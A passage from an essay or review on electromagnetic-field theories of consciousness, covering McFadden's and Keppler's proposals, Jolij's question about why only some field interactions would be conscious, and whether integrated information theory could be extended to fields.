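Theories that place consciousness in the nearby electromagnetic field avoid that problem. Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist, has defended one for many years. Jolij discusses a related proposal by Joachim Keppler, in which the brain interacts with the lowest-energy state of the electromagnetic field throughout space, and asks why some electromagnetic interactions should be conscious and others not. The same question applies to McFadden's theory, since radios and refrigerators also have electromagnetic fields. The exclusion rule might provide an answer if theorists could score a field as they score a network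 of neurons, and Kent mentions a speculative attempt to extend integrated information theory to fields. The result would be little threat to the view that consciousness comes from the brain alone, because a field inside the brain that acts on its neurons can count as one of the brain's physical features, just as the chemistry of its cells does.
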